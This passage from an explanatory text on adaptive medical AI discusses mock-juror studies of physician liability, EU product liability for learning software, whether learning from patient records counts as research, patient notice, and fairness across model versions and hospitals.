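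Courts have decided few cases about injuries from medical AI, so the best evidence on how they might assign blame comes from experiments with members of the public acting as jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer gave 2,000 American adults a case in which a patient was harmed after a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice. Participants judged physicians who accepted advice to give standard care more reasonable than those who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage.

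In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had participants read about a radiologist who overlooked a brain bleed. When no AI was used, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share was 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, a difference that could be due to chance, and 73% when the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed.

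Both studies used short written cases, without the judge's instructions and weeks of expert testimony that a real jury gets. Most claims also settle before trial. But even without a verdict, the second result gives clinicians a reason to accept flags they think are wrong. Accepting them would increase automation bias and, in a tool that learns from acceptances, add wrong labels to the next training file.

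In a two-way arrangement, the log shows when a clinician disagreed with the tool and kept her own view, which is the evidence that worked against the radiologist. The records can also support the clinician. A note such as "pulse explained by pain, no confusion, recheck at 04:00" shows that she considered the alert, and the tool's precision shows how often such alerts are false. The hospital should keep both, along with the version of the model that was running, because nobody can reproduce the warning without it.

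Makers' liability is changing faster in Europe than in the US. The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured patient can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale, and makers remain liable for defects in updates under their control. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable as its maker, so a hospital that retrains a model on its own may take on that liability.

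### Whether learning from patients is research

The man on the surgical ward came to hospital for an operation, and his record helped to train model 3.2. US rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". Research on people normally needs ethical review and often consent, while improving a hospital's own service generally needs neither. Lowering the threshold on the surgical wards after reviewing past cases looks like service improvement, but randomly withholding alerts to obtain clean data looks like research. Retraining a product for hundreds of hospitals falls between the two.

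In *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (2024), Sparrow, Hatherley and two colleagues argue that there is a strong initial case for regulating continuous learning in medical AI as research and treating the patients involved as research subjects. An adaptive tool changes to perform better on future patients, so each use serves a purpose beyond the current patient's care.

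The main objection is that asking every patient for research consent before a sepsis check would delay care and leave gaps in the data. Supporters of the learning health system, in which hospitals routinely study the care they give, raise a deeper objection. In a 2013 ethics framework for such systems, Ruth Faden and colleagues questioned the sharp line between research and treatment and argued that patients have some obligation to contribute to learning that benefits everyone.

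The degree of added risk seems a better guide than the label. Reading a record after the patient has gone home adds a privacy risk but does not change treatment, whereas using a recently updated adaptive model or a hold-out group does affect treatment. The hospital could send projects that affect treatment to an ethics committee and handle record reviews under its usual rules for records. In the US, a hospital can generally use its own records to improve care without asking each patient, but a maker that wants identifiable records to develop its product usually needs permission.

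Whatever the legal category, the hospital should tell patients about the tool. For the sepsis tool, a notice at admission could explain that software helps staff look for sepsis, that a nurse or doctor decides on treatment, that the software changes from time to time, and that the hospital and the maker use past records to improve it. The notice should tell patients how to object to this use of their records. It should also explain that if a patient objects, the maker can leave their record out of the next training file but can't easily remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

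Version numbers would mean little to most patients, but a change to the tool matters to a patient when it alters a choice they face. If an AI's score is the main reason for recommending surgery, and the latest version gives a different answer from last month's version, the patient should hear both facts.

### Fairness between patients treated under different versions

Updates can leave some patients better off and others worse off even when each version is better than the last. *Diachronic and Synchronic Variation in the Performance of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) distinguishes variation over time from variation between places at the same time. With variation over time, the patients whose missed diagnoses help improve the tool are not the ones who benefit from the improvement. The same is true of most medical progress, but participants in a drug trial have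 usually agreed to take part and have a committee looking after their interests.

Local versions make the differences between places easier to see. At a hospital that had recalibrated the sepsis tool, the surgical patient's first score would have been 9% instead of 18%, too low for an alert at the usual threshold. If sepsis is less common among similar patients there, 9% is the better estimate and the difference is fair. But if the hospital just tests fewer patients, its records understate how common sepsis is, and recalibration lowers later patients' scores because earlier cases were missed.

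A shared model usually fits large hospitals better than small ones, so giving every hospital the same version would still be unfair. Delaying an improvement until every hospital can install it would also harm patients who could have benefited sooner. A reasonable minimum is that no hospital's version should perform worse for any group than the version the regulator first reviewed, and that small hospitals should get help with the testing needed to show this.

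An updated tool can still help some patients who were assessed by an earlier version. In its guidance on change control plans, the FDA asks makers whether they will rerun old data through an updated model, and whether they will tell patients if the result changes in a way that matters. Rerunning old data would be pointless for sepsis, because the illness is over within days. But a new version of a tool that reads chest scans might flag 40 possible cancers among the 10,000 patients cleared last year. Most of the flags would probably be false alarms, and following them up would cause worry and extra scans. Before installing the update, the hospital should decide who would review any flagged scans and who would call the patients.
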